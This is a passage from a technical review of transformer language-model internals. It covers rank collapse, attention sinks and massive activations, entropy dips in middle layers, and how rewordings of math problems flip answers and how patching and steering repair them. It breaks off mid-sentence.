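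With skip connections, the network's output is a sum over many paths. At each layer, a path either goes through one of the heads or bypasses the layer, and one path bypasses every layer and delivers the input unchanged. Dong and colleagues proved that for infinitely many settings of the weights, the residual stays at or above its starting value at every depth. Their simplest example sets all value matrices to zero, so that attention adds nothing. The result shows that collapse is avoidable, but it doesn't guarantee that a trained model avoids it. They left a stronger guarantee as an open problem.

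MLPs have a weaker effect. An MLP multiplies $c$ by a factor that measures how much it can stretch differences, so a large factor can slow the collapse or mean that it is no longer guaranteed. But an MLP that stretches small differences may also amplify the effects of noise in the input.

Dong and colleagues also trained small six-layer models on tasks such as sorting letters, then tested paths grouped by length. Paths through a single head reached accuracy above 0.6 on sorting, while long paths did little better than guessing. This suggests that the models relied mostly on short paths, which involve little repeated averaging.

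### Identical tokens stop attention from learning

According to *Signal Propagation in Transformers* (Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues, 2022), skip connections do not fully prevent token representations from becoming alike. The paper studies networks with random weights, as at the start of training, and assumes that each token attends equally to all tokens and that the MLPs are linear. Under these assumptions, the average correlation between tokens still approaches 1 as the number of layers grows, even with skip connections at full strength.

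This is compatible with Dong and colleagues' result, because they measured absolute differences. As in the two-token example, differences can grow while the vectors point in increasingly similar directions. Noci and colleagues' formulas imply that the squared length of the part all tokens share doubles in each layer relative to that of the part that differs. They left normalization out of the theory, but in their measurements similarity rose more slowly when normalization came before each component, as it does in Llama. Scaling down what each layer adds in proportion to $1/\sqrt{L}$ keeps the correlation below 1 even in the limit.

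High similarity between tokens is a problem for training. Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, which measures how the loss responds to a small change in that weight. If all tokens have the same vector, any weighted average of them is that same vector, so changing the queries and keys doesn't change the output. Their gradient is therefore zero, and the model can't learn where to attend.

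Partial collapse also weakens the gradient of the query weights. If $\rho$ is the correlation between tokens, the expected squared gradient is proportional to $(1-\rho)^2$, so at a correlation of 0.9 it is 1 percent of its value for uncorrelated tokens. The gradient of the value matrix grows with $\rho$, so training can still change what a head passes on when it can hardly change which tokens the head attends to. When Noci and colleagues trained translation models of increasing depth, the deeper ones had more trouble getting out of this partly collapsed state.

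### Masks and normalization

The proof by Dong and colleagues requires every token to attend to every other, which does not happen in a decoder-only model. *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* (Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues, 2024) replaces this with a much weaker condition, that all tokens can attend to some common token, directly or through others over several layers. In a decoder-only model, this is the first token.

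Under this condition, and still without skip connections or MLPs, the differences between tokens shrink at least exponentially, though not doubly exponentially. The factor per layer is $(1-\epsilon^r)^{1/r}$, where $\epsilon$ is the smallest attention weight between connected tokens and $r$ is the number of steps from the common token to the furthest one. In the one-way example above, $\epsilon$ is 0.25 and $r$ is 1, which gives the factor of 0.75 calculated there. Restricting attention to nearby tokens increases $r$ and so slows the collapse.

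Dong and colleagues argued that normalization plays no role, since rescaling cannot raise the rank of a matrix. Wu and colleagues showed that it can matter a great deal, depending on the value matrices. If these matrices only rotate or reflect the vectors, and the starting vectors meet certain conditions, the tokens still collapse exponentially. With other value matrices, the tokens can settle into states of any rank from one to the maximum.

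For example, suppose two tokens have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), and attention gives each token 0.75 of its own vector plus 0.25 of the other's. The results are (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), which are more alike. If the value matrix then halves the first coordinate, which both tokens share, the vectors become (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5). These point in the original directions but are half as long. Without normalization, the vectors would keep shrinking towards zero with each layer, and the difference between them would vanish. Normalization restores their length in every layer, so the two tokens stay at right angles at any depth.

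### Long inputs and rounding

Suppose an input consists of one 0 followed by a thousand 1s, and the last position takes the plain average. The result is 1000/1001, or 0.999001. Adding one more 1 changes it to 1001/1002, or 0.999002, a difference of only about a millionth.

Language models often calculate in bf16, a 16-bit number format that stores values just below 1 in steps of about 0.004. Both averages round to exactly 1, the same as the average of an input without the 0. Even inputs with 20 ones and a 0 and with 21 ones and a 0 have the same average in this format.

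Barbero and colleagues, whose measurements on rows of repeated digits came up earlier, proved a theorem that extends this argument to a whole transformer, including the skip connections and MLPs that the theorems on pure attention leave out. It compares a sequence with a copy that has its last token repeated once more at the end. The last position starts with the same vector in both, so the skip connection contributes the same vector to each. As the sequence grows, the attention weight on the extra token goes to zero, and the weights on the other tokens become nearly equal in the two cases. The two states at the last position are therefore almost identical after the first layer, and the same argument applies to every later layer.

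The proof requires both sequences to end in the same token. Lee describes the collapse as affecting two sequences that differ only in their last token, but the proof doesn't cover that case, because the skip connection could keep their representations different. Barbero and colleagues also use a counterexample to show why the influence of position has to fade with distance. If the attention scores alternate between 1 and 0 along one sequence and between 0 and 1 along the other, the resulting weights never converge, however long the sequences are.

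In Gemma 7B, using random digits instead of a repeated digit delayed the collapse, though the gap between final states still tended to shrink as the sequence grew longer. When the task was to copy a long row of 1s, adding a comma after every third digit kept the final states well apart.

Barbero and colleagues also tested Gemini 1.5. When they asked for the last digit of a row of ones that ended in 0, it started to answer "one" once the row reached about 300 digits. It did much better at naming the first digit of a row that began with 0. When it had to count long rows of ones, its most common answer was 100. These failures fit the theory, but the team measured hidden states only in Gemma, so the link is an inference. A hint that the last digit might not be a 1 improved the answers considerably, so in those cases the model must still have been able to retrieve the 0.

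### Over-squashing

The theorem above says nothing about a single word in the middle of a long text. For this, Barbero and colleagues asked how much the final vector $y_n$ changes if the starting vector $v_i^{(0)}$ of token $i$ changes slightly. They derived an upper limit:

$$\left\|\frac{\partial y_n}{\partial v_i^{(0)}}\right\| \le C \sum_{\text{paths } i \to n}\ \prod_{\ell}\ \bar\alpha^{(\ell)}$$

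A path goes from token $i$ to the last position in one step per layer, and each step either stays in place or moves to a later position. Each $\bar\alpha^{(\ell)}$ is the attention weight of one step, adjusted for normalization. If the step stays in place, the skip connection adds 1 to this weight. $C$ is a constant. A token can have little influence because few paths start from it or because the weights along them are small. This loss of sensitivity is called over-squashing, a term from research on graph neural networks, where information from many nodes has to fit into one vector of fixed size.

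Information from early tokens can reach the last position by more paths than information from later tokens. In a text of five tokens and a network of three layers, 15 paths lead to the last position from the first token, but only one from the last token. In the one-way example, which has no skip connections, 94 percent of the second token's value comes from the first token after ten layers, and 6 percent is its own. Barbero and colleagues prove that, under special assumptions, the final vector depends only on the first token in the limit of infinitely many layers.

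Language models tend to retrieve facts better from the beginning or end of a long text than from the middle. The number of paths could explain the advantage of the beginning. Barbero and colleagues suggest that the end has an advantage because models learn in training to favour recent tokens. But the formula gives only an upper limit on a token's influence, so a token with many paths may still have little. The derivation also treats the attention weights as fixed, although changing a word normally changes them.

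### Collapse early in pretraining

Early in training, the hidden states of real language models become nearly parallel. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, examined early checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open models. They gave each model 100 school science questions, had it generate eight tokens per question, and compared the last-layer states that produced those tokens. In models of 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the average cosine similarity was between 0.4 and 0.65 before training and rose above 0.9 within a few steps. Many of the answers repeated a single token, such as a line break.

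The stage can be short. In OLMo-2 7B, another open model, the similarity fell from about 0.93 at step 150, the earliest checkpoint available, to about 0.43 at step 600.

A large offset shared by all states could inflate these figures, because it raises uncentered cosine similarity. Repetition could also inflate them, because a model that keeps generating line breaks receives nearly identical input. The results were similar when the models sampled tokens at random according to their probabilities, which makes repetition a less likely explanation but doesn't rule out an offset.

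The theorems about depth do not explain this collapse, because it appears only after training has begun and Gopalani and Hu also found it in models with a single layer. They trained one such model to add neighbouring numbers in a sequence. Similarity between the model's states rose to about 0.95 at the attention step, while the model was still failing at most of the task. When they multiplied the attention on the relevant numbers by ten from the start, similarity peaked at only about 0.6 and the model learned faster. Reducing that attention prolonged the collapse. At least in this task, the states stay alike until the model has learned where to attend.

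### What the theory leaves open about finished models

None of the theorems about depth covers a trained model that combines skip connections, MLPs and normalization. Several of them also describe a limit that the network approaches as layers are added, so they don't establish how close a particular 32-layer model gets. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) write in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that rank collapse really occurs only in linear systems, and argue that trained models limit the mixing by directing much of their attention to the first token.

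Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts almost surely have different last-token states. In a more demanding test than comparing random prompts, they took the ten prompts whose states were closest together, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared all the results. They found no matches in GPT-2 Small or Gemma 3 1B among more than 343 billion pairs per model. In GPT-2 Small, the smallest distance between prompts' states rose with prompt length at first and then leveled off, with no sign of collapse in longer prompts.

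This does not rule out the collapse on long rows of repeated digits, because the proof assumes exact arithmetic, in which 1000/1001 and 1001/1002 are different numbers. Limited-precision arithmetic can round them to the same value.

Nikolaou and colleagues also reconstructed prompts from hidden states. Their method recovers the tokens in order, trying candidates for each position until the model's state matches the recorded one. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, without error. But it needs the recorded states at every position, while the model predicts the next token from only the final state at the last position. Exact matching is also much more sensitive to small differences than the model's own processing, so two states that the method can tell apart may still lead to the same answer.

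## Is the narrowing in the middle layers a failure?

In many working language models, the matrix entropy of a text's hidden states falls steeply in the middle layers and rises again towards the output. Skean and colleagues found this dip in Pythia, where it deepened during training and was larger in bigger models. The layers around the middle often produced the best sentence embeddings despite this apparent collapse. These embeddings are single vectors that represent whole texts in tasks such as search and sorting. On 32 embedding tasks, the best intermediate layer beat the last layer by 2 to 16 percent on average.

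BERT, which reads a text in both directions, kept a high entropy throughout its layers, while an image model that predicts patches in order had the same dip as Pythia. Skean and colleagues therefore suggested that predicting a sequence step by step leads a model to discard redundant detail in its middle layers. Later work found that the length of one vector causes much of the dip.

### One very long vector

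In the middle layers of most decoder-only models, the first token's hidden state contains a few values thousands of times larger than usual. Researchers call these values massive activations. The first token is often a fixed marker placed at the start of every text.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traced how these values arise in Llama 2 7B. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every text. This turns its vector towards a direction that the MLP of an early layer amplifies enormously. The position matters far more than the word. In seven Llama and Qwen models, over 98 percent of the vocabulary developed massive activations when placed first. The values then stay in the residual stream until one or a few late layers cancel them by adding nearly opposite values.

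Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved that such a vector forces the entropy down. Let $X$ be the matrix of a text's hidden states at one layer, with the first token's state $x_0$ in the top row. Define

$$M = \|x_0\|^2, \qquad R = \sum_{i\neq 0}\|x_i\|^2, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i\neq 0}\|x_i\|^2\cos^2\theta_i$$

where $\theta_i$ is the angle between $x_i$ and $x_0$. The alignment $\alpha$ is 0 if all other tokens are at right angles to the first and 1 if they all lie along its direction. The theorem is that the largest singular value $\sigma_1$ satisfies

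$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R$$

$\sigma_1^2$ is the largest value that $\|Xv\|^2$ can take for any vector $v$ of length 1. If $v$ points along $x_0$, the first token contributes $M$ and the others contribute $\alpha R$, so $\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R$.

All squared singular values together add up to $M+R$. With $c = M/R$, the top direction's share of this total, or energy, is therefore at least $p = (c+\alpha)/(c+1)$. The entropy is highest when the rest is spread evenly over the remaining $r-1$ directions, where $r$ is the rank of $X$. When the first token dominates, this gives the bound

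$$H(X) \le -p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)+(1-p)\log(r-1)$$

If a text has 100 tokens, and the first vector has length 99 while the other 99 vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to it, then $M$ is 9,801, $R$ is 99 and $c$ is 99. The top direction therefore holds at least 99 percent of the energy. The entropy is at most 0.010 + 0.046 + 0.046, or about 0.10 nats (units of the natural logarithm), out of a possible 4.6, which corresponds to 1.1 effective directions.

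The other 99 tokens hardly affect this result, whether they are as different from one another as possible or all the same:

| The other 99 tokens | Entropy with the first token | Entropy without it |
|---|---|---|
| All at right angles to one another | 0.102 | 4.595 |
| All identical | 0.056 | 0 |

In Pythia 410M, the measured entropy of the middle layers was almost exactly at the bound. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also tested the cause in Llama 3 8B by deleting what the first layer's MLP adds to the first token. The first token's vector then stayed at most twice as long as the others, instead of about a hundred times as long, and entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. The deletion also removed all the attention sinks, counted here as heads that give the first token at least 30 percent of their attention on average. Sinks normally make up 85 to 100 percent of the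 heads in the affected layers.

It is unclear how much variety the deletion restored, because the paper's text gives the entropies in bits but its plots label them "normalized entropy". If the 0.5 is in bits, it corresponds to only 1.4 effective directions, which is still extremely narrow. If it means half of the maximum, a text of 100 tokens would use about 10 effective directions.

### What remains without the first token

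Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues always kept the first token in the matrix. Their deletion of the sinks doesn't show the other tokens' entropy in the intact model, because it changes everything that later layers compute. The direct test would be to drop the first row of the intact model's matrix and recalculate the entropy at each layer.

Skean and colleagues provide indirect evidence. They measured entropy after each step inside a layer and found that it dropped markedly only in the residual stream. The normalized vectors and the outputs of attention and the MLP often showed only mild compression. The long first vector would explain this, since normalization gives every token about the same length, so the first token counts about as much as any other. Normalization also means that the model's components receive much more varied input than the residual stream's entropy suggests.

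Some narrowing among the other tokens is still likely. *OrthoRank* (2025) reports that these tokens point increasingly toward the first token after the layer where the sink appears. The argument behind the theorem also applies to these tokens alone, so the first token's direction holds at least a share $\alpha$ of their energy. If each had a cosine of 0.5 with the first token, the share would be at least a quarter. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that $\alpha R$ is small compared with $M$, but this doesn't show that $\alpha$ is small, because $\alpha R$ would be small compared with $M$ in the example above even if $\alpha$ were 1.

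In an 8-billion-parameter Llama, leaving out the first token also raises the measured average entropy of the attention weights from 1.21 to 2.61, according to *Contribution Weights* (2026). Attention among the remaining tokens is therefore much less concentrated than the overall figure suggests.

### Do attention sinks protect the other tokens?

In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero and colleagues argue that putting most of the attention on a first token with no content protects the other tokens from over-mixing, the repeated averaging that can make tokens alike. If 0.8 of a token's attention goes to the first position, at most 0.2 is left for all the others. Ignoring skip connections, information that passes through three such steps is scaled by at most 0.2³ = 0.008.

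For this to work, the first token must add little. Barbero and colleagues examined a head in Gemma 7B that responds when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the first token. The vector it takes from the first token is the shortest of all, so the head does almost nothing by default. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found that in deeper layers, the heads with the strongest sinks were the least needed.

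Barbero and colleagues then changed one word of a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", and followed the effect through Gemma 7B. The change disturbed the other tokens much more when the researchers removed the marker at the start of the prompt. Part of this increase may come from the removal itself, if the model was rarely trained on text without the marker. They also predicted that larger models would have stronger sinks, and about 80 percent of the attention heads in Llama 3.1 405B had strong ones.

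Sun and colleagues dispute that massive activations, sinks and good predictions depend on one another. They trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch, changing one thing at a time. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better:

| Version | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalization after each component | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
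| Trained only on predictions at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| Attention with a gate on each channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |

The extra normalization removed most of the massive activation but kept the sinks. Training only on late positions did the opposite. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help attention heads ignore distant text when nearby words are enough for the prediction.

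The gated version had neither and predicted just as well. A gate lets the model turn down an attention output depending on the current hidden state, which is close to what Barbero and colleagues think a sink does. So it may well be that models need a way to switch heads off, and that standard attention learns sinks as a workaround. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) argues that standard attention needs sinks for certain tasks where the right output depends on a trigger.

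A model that has sinks comes to rely on them. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), removing the sinks completely made performance worse, although moderately weakening them improved it.

The order of events also varies. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports that massive activations appeared two layers before the sinks in GPT-2, one layer before them in Pythia and at the same layer in Llama. But in *Before Attention Sinks Form*, Yang and Song (2026) found that the sink came first for some prompts. In Qwen3, the sink formed at layer 3 for 10 prompts and at layer 7 for 40, while the extreme activation appeared at layer 6 for both groups.

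Yang and Song also found that the spread of the hidden states over directions shifts two to three layers before a sink forms, and that a single extreme value didn't account for the shift. When they edited this spread without changing the directions themselves, later sinks became weaker in Qwen2.5 and GLM-Z1 but stronger in GPT-OSS. The massive activation therefore explains the very low entropy well, but it explains the sinks less completely.

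### Mix, compress, refine

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues combine these findings into a theory of what the layers do. In roughly the first fifth of the network, attention is diffuse and tokens exchange information widely. The massive activation then starts a compression phase, which lasts until about 85 percent of the depth. During this phase, sinks limit further mixing. In the last layers, the other tokens' vectors grow until the first token's vector no longer dominates. Many heads then attend to the current token or the one before it, which refines the prediction.

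The theory would explain why studies disagree about the best layer. Embedding tasks did best between 25 and 75 percent of the model's depth, consistent with Skean and colleagues' results. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also used the logit lens to read next-word predictions from each layer, and these predictions kept improving up to the last layer. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions hardly rose before 40 to 60 percent of the depth. The tuned lens gave similar curves for these questions, so the logit lens's known bias probably doesn't explain the late rise.

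It is harder to show that the compression itself improves the embeddings. In the worked example, the entropy is close to its minimum even though the other 99 tokens have lost no information. Good embeddings and low entropy may just occur at similar depths.

In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) found that the narrowest layers aren't always the ones that represent meaning best. They tested whether models represent a sentence as closer to a paraphrase than to a distractor that shares most of its words but means something else. For instance, "The dog chased the cat" should be closer to "The cat was chased by the dog" than to "The cat chased the dog". In Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, averaged hidden states were worse at this around the middle than in the layers on either side. Classification and retrieval scores also dipped there,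 and probes had the most trouble identifying the input token. The best layers came later, where entropy was rising again.

The averaging may have contributed to the dip on paraphrases. If the first vector is 99 times as long as the others, it dominates the average. Once the averages are rescaled to length 1, the distance between two texts depends on the sum of their other vectors, so a paraphrase with more tokens than the original can seem further from it than a distractor with the same number of tokens as the original. This wouldn't explain the probe results, which come from individual tokens.

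One embedding model that Rizwan and colleagues tested had a similar valley in quality, although its entropy barely changed with depth. Evo, a model of DNA sequences, produced its best embeddings at layer 10, just before compression began at layer 11 (*Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models*, 2026). The best layer can thus come before, during or after the dip, so entropy alone is a poor guide to which layer is best.

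A model also does not need a compression phase to predict text well. *Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors* (2026) found the three phases in a standard transformer but no clear dip in models with gated attention. Sun and colleagues made a change of this type without raising perplexity.

### What a low entropy can diagnose

A very low entropy reliably shows that one direction dominates the matrix. In a standard decoder-only model, the likely cause is the first token, and the entropy then contains almost no information about the rest of the text. One long vector can bring normalized entropy down to nearly zero while every other token's representation is intact, although *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) treats such a fall as a collapse of the token representations. A comparison of damaged and clean input should therefore leave out the first token.

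Even with the first token excluded, low entropy can be the right response to the input. When Skean and colleagues repeated more of the tokens in a prompt, entropy in Pythia's middle layers fell, as it should when there is less to represent. Random tokens raised entropy, most of all in the early layers, so damaged input can have higher entropy than clean input.

Entropy also gives little weight to weak directions, which may hold information that later layers need. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) tested this in Pythia 2.8B and Qwen2.5 7B by keeping only the strongest directions of the hidden states at the narrowest point. This disrupted the final layer's comparison of possible answers more than the same cut three layers earlier or later. The weaker directions of the compressed states still held information that the later layers used.

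## How do small changes of wording grow into wrong answers across the layers?

Rewriting "$5" as "5 dollars" doesn't change a math problem, but it gives the model different tokens and therefore different starting vectors. Each layer can shrink this difference, leave it unchanged or enlarge it. Such a rewording can lead to a wrong answer, which is surprising because models can answer correctly even when many words of a question are missing.

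In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and KC followed such failures through the layers and tried to repair them. They conclude that the difference cascades from layer to layer, and that models fail in distinct ways that predict how hard the repair will be. The evidence for both conclusions is weaker than it first appears.

### Swapped names and rewritten numbers

The study uses 677 problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math word problems. Han and colleagues replaced the characters' names in 341 of them and changed how the numbers were written in the other 336, for instance from "60%" to "60 percent". Three assistant models answered both versions, always choosing the most probable next token, so random sampling can't explain a changed answer. A pair counts as a flip if the model solves the original but not the reworded version.

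| Model | Flips, all pairs | Names swapped | Numbers rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 45.1% | 27.3% | 63.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 33.5% | 23.5% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28.8% | 18.2% | 39.6% |

These rates are hard to reconcile with other measurements. A model can only flip problems that it solves in the original wording, so Mistral must have solved at least 63 percent of the problems before their numbers were rewritten. But Labiosa and colleagues measured only 60 percent accuracy on GSM8K for the next version of the same assistant, and Qian, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *VarBench*, measured just 36 percent for a Mistral 7B of that later version. Llama must have lost at least 44 percent of its right answers when the numbers were rewritten, whereas it lost only 10 to 13 percent to typing errors in Labiosa and colleagues' tests. Even when Qian and colleagues replaced the numbers with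 new values, Llama's accuracy fell by just 36 points.

Model versions, prompts and scoring differ between these studies, and the 677 problems may be easier than average. Scoring may also have created some of the flips, because the models had to write their final answer after a marker, and a problem that mentions "5 dollars" may lead a model to write "20 dollars" where the scoring program requires "20". Han and colleagues don't report accuracy on the original problems, so it's unclear how many right answers could have flipped to wrong ones.

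They also don't count answers that changed from wrong to right. In *perturber* (2026), which presents a tool for making harmless edits, swapping easily confused words changed around fifty answers in each model but left overall accuracy almost the same, because it repaired about as many answers as it broke. Some changed answers may therefore be close calls that almost any edit could tip either way.

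### Does the difference grow with depth?

Han and colleagues used the logit lens to find the first layer at which the two versions have different top predictions. In all three models, this layer came earlier for flipped pairs than for stable ones. The gap was small, however, and stable pairs diverged too:

| Model | First divergence, flipped | First divergence, stable | Amplification index, flipped | Amplification index, stable |
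|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B (32 layers) | 9.1 | 11.6 | 0.616 | 0.545 |
| Llama 3 8B (32 layers) | 13.0 | 14.7 | 0.548 | 0.511 |
| Qwen2.5 7B (28 layers) | 17.2 | 19.5 | 0.500 | 0.472 |

The last two columns show the Cascading Amplification Index, which Han and colleagues introduced to measure whether the difference keeps growing. Let $\Delta_l$ be the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two lens predictions at layer $l$, $l_0$ the layer of first divergence and $L$ the last layer. Then

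$$\mathrm{CAI} = \frac{\text{number of steps from } l_0 \text{ to } L \text{ with } \Delta_l < \Delta_{l+1}}{L-l_0}$$

The index is the share of layer-to-layer steps where the divergence rises. If the divergences are 0.1, 0.2, 0.15, 0.3 and 0.4, it rises in three of the four steps, so the index is 0.75.

The index does not depend on how large the rises are. A divergence that rises from 0.10 to 0.14 in four equal steps has an index of 1. One that jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 and then falls to 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 has an index of 0.25, even though it ends more than four times as high as the first.

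This may be one reason why the index predicts failure poorly. Its AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen flipped pair has a higher index than a randomly chosen stable pair, and guessing gives 0.5. The index scored 0.679 for Mistral, 0.593 for Llama and 0.560 for Qwen. The layer of first divergence did worse for Mistral (0.579) and Llama (0.540) and slightly better for Qwen (0.605). Neither measure could warn a user in advance, because both also require the original wording.

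In Mistral, the divergence was about 1.7 times as large for flipped pairs as for stable ones at layer 4, and 9.9 times as large at the last layer. Much of this growth follows from how the pairs were selected, because at the last layer the lens shows the model's actual prediction, and flipped pairs are by definition those with different answers.

The measurements also come from the position of the answer, but the mistake may have occurred several steps earlier in the written solution. If the model has already written different calculations for the two versions, the divergence at the answer reflects those calculations as well as the rewording.

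### Localized, distributed and entangled failures

Han and colleagues tested the first 60 flipped problems for each model. They inserted hidden states from the original problem into the run on the reworded one, one layer at a time, at the positions where the tokens differ. This restored the right answer in 43 problems for Llama, 3 for Mistral and none for Qwen.

They also deleted the output of a single attention or MLP component and checked whether the answer became right. Deleting attention in some layer restored 27 of Mistral's answers, and deleting an MLP restored 21. For Qwen the numbers were 24 and 29. From these results they defined three types of failure:

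- **Localized:** patching restores more than half of the answers (Llama).
- **Distributed:** patching restores less than a tenth, and deleting attention restores more answers than deleting MLPs (Mistral).
- **Entangled:** patching restores less than a tenth, and deleting MLPs restores more answers than deleting attention (Qwen).

The distinction between "distributed" and "entangled" depends on differences of six and five problems out of 60, which could easily be due to chance. Each type also has only one model, so it could be a peculiarity of that model rather than a general type of failure.

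The zero for Qwen is also suspicious because a patch right after the first layer should restore most answers in any model, however widely the damage spreads later. The difference in wording has had only one layer in which to spread to other tokens, so the patch should nearly undo it. A zero at every layer suggests that the patch didn't work as intended, perhaps because "5 dollars" and "$5" split into different numbers of tokens and the inserted vectors went to the wrong positions. Patching also worked poorly on Qwen2.5 7B in the tests by Labiosa and colleagues.

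### The repairs

Han and colleagues tried three repairs. Steering adds a fixed vector to the hidden states at chosen layers. The vector is the average difference between original and reworded inputs over 100 examples. Layer fine-tuning retrains a few layers and freezes the rest. For Llama they chose layers 3 to 5, which hold 8.2 percent of the weights. Rank-one editing, which they tried only on Qwen, makes a small, targeted change to the weights of an MLP.

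Steering restored 27 of Llama's 222 flipped answers, and fine-tuning restored 25. The success rates for Qwen and Mistral were at most about half as high. Rank-one editing made Qwen worse, with a reported recovery of −2 out of 180, and most of the edited answers were malformed.

Han and colleagues take the better results for Llama as confirmation that localized failures are easier to repair. Their own deletion experiment suggests a simpler explanation. They report how many layers, on average, restored a problem's answer when they deleted a component there. Dividing this by the number of layers gives the success rate of deleting a component in a randomly chosen layer:

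| Model | Steering | Layer fine-tuning | Deleting attention in a random layer | Deleting the MLP in a random layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.2% | 11.3% | 18.1% | 15.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.2% | 7.2% | 6.3% | 7.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 5.2% | 4.9% | 3.5% | 2.4% |

Random deletion did better than either repair for Llama and about as well for Qwen. The comparison is rough because the deletions cover only 60 problems per model, but the models rank in the same order in every column. Llama's failures may have a smaller margin between the wrong and right answers, so that almost any disturbance can restore the right one. A steering vector in a random direction would have tested this, but the study has no such control.

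Han and colleagues also didn't count the problems that the model solved in both wordings before the repair but got wrong after it. Their recovery figure covers only flipped problems that the repaired model now solves, and they don't report how the repaired models do on the original wording. If Llama solved 78 percent of the originals, the accuracy that Labiosa and colleagues measured on GSM8K, it solved about 304 problems in both versions. Getting 27 of those wrong after steering, or 9 percent, would cancel the gain.

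The negative figure for rank-one editing can't come from the same count, because all flipped problems start out wrong and the number that become right can't fall below zero. Han and colleagues don't explain what other comparison it comes from.

### Right answers from badly damaged input

Garg and Beck studied the opposite case, where the answer survives. They trained a small 10-layer model, with attention but no MLPs, to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. When they replaced 10 percent of the numbers with zeros, the model still predicted the next number correctly 95 percent of the time. With 30 percent replaced, accuracy was 67 percent. They call this ability spontaneous context restoration because the model was trained only on intact sequences.

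Garg and Beck then patched clean states into the damaged runs. At the first layer, a patch at a damaged number changed the score of the right answer about 20 times as much as a patch at an intact one. By layers 3 to 4, patches at intact numbers had the larger effect, and patches at damaged numbers had almost no effect. In later layers, the effect moved to the last position. Five pretrained models with 1 to 32 billion parameters showed the same movement from damaged to intact positions, though the depth at which it happened varied with the task. For these tests, Garg and Beck used only damage that left the number of tokens unchanged, so that the inserted vectors matched the right positions.

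The movement shows where the damage matters at each depth, but it doesn't show that the model rebuilds the missing content, because information has to reach the last position in both failed and successful runs. In a sequence like 2, 4, 0, 8, 10, the model can also find the next number from the intact ones without recovering the 6. It can likewise answer the natural-language questions from the words that are left. One asks which skin surface produces the most heat when George rubs his hands. Even with half the words replaced, "warm" and "rubbing" remain, along with all the answer choices, including "dry palms".

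Studies of misspelled words give better evidence that models recover words. *Word Form Matters* (2025) reports that the representations of scrambled words get closer to the intended meaning from layer to layer, though less so with heavier scrambling. This recovery relied mainly on the remaining letters and little on the surrounding text. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) found that in Gemma 2 models, more typo-related neurons were active between about 20 and 40 percent of the depth when typos did no harm. This is only a correlation, but it is consistent with repair in the early to middle layers.

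Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, inserted an invisible character after every letter of GSM8K problems, which splits each word into single letters with noise between them. Qwen3 30B solved 57.5 percent of these problems when it could reason at length, compared with 95.6 percent of the clean ones. When the model wrote out a clean copy of the problem, it produced "the" as one token instead of spelling it letter by letter. Zhuo and colleagues hypothesize that the layers had already recovered the word.

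### How successful and failed runs differ

In Garg and Beck's small model, the state at the last position stayed close to its clean counterpart when the answer stayed correct, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95. In failed runs, the similarity fell to about 0.40 by the final layer. The pattern was less clear in pretrained models, where successful and failed runs on multiple-choice questions often had similar cosines.

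Damage can remain in the hidden states even when the model answers correctly. A probe could tell damaged from clean prompts almost perfectly throughout the layers of the pretrained models, but in successful runs the difference has little effect on the answer.

To see how this effect builds up, Garg and Beck moved a clean state step by step towards its damaged version. At each step, they compared the actual change in the answer's logit with a straight-line prediction from the slope at the clean state. A quarter of the way along, the prediction was good for both successful and failed runs. At the full distance, its error was several times larger in failed runs, with the widest gap in late layers. The logit therefore seems to change roughly in proportion to the distance moved in successful runs, but disproportionately in failed ones. Part of the gap follows from the definition of a failed run,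 which is one where the right answer lost its lead.

A probe on the first layer's state at the end of the prompt predicted failure with an average AUC of 0.78. Unlike the amplification index, it doesn't need a clean version of the prompt. Flagging the riskiest 10 percent of prompts caught 16 to 33 percent of the failures. These figures pool light and heavy damage, so the probe may partly detect how damaged a prompt is.

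After fine-tuning on damaged sequences, the small model could lose 90 percent of the numbers before accuracy fell to half, up from 40 percent, while accuracy on clean sequences hardly changed. The gains in robustness for Llama 3 8B were smaller and depended on the task and the type of damage.

### When a layer shrinks or enlarges a difference

The skip connection helps explain why both outcomes are possible. Let $\delta$ be the difference between two hidden states as they enter a component, and $J\delta$ the resulting difference in what the component adds. For small differences, the matrix $J$ describes the component's response. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, write the squared length of the new difference as

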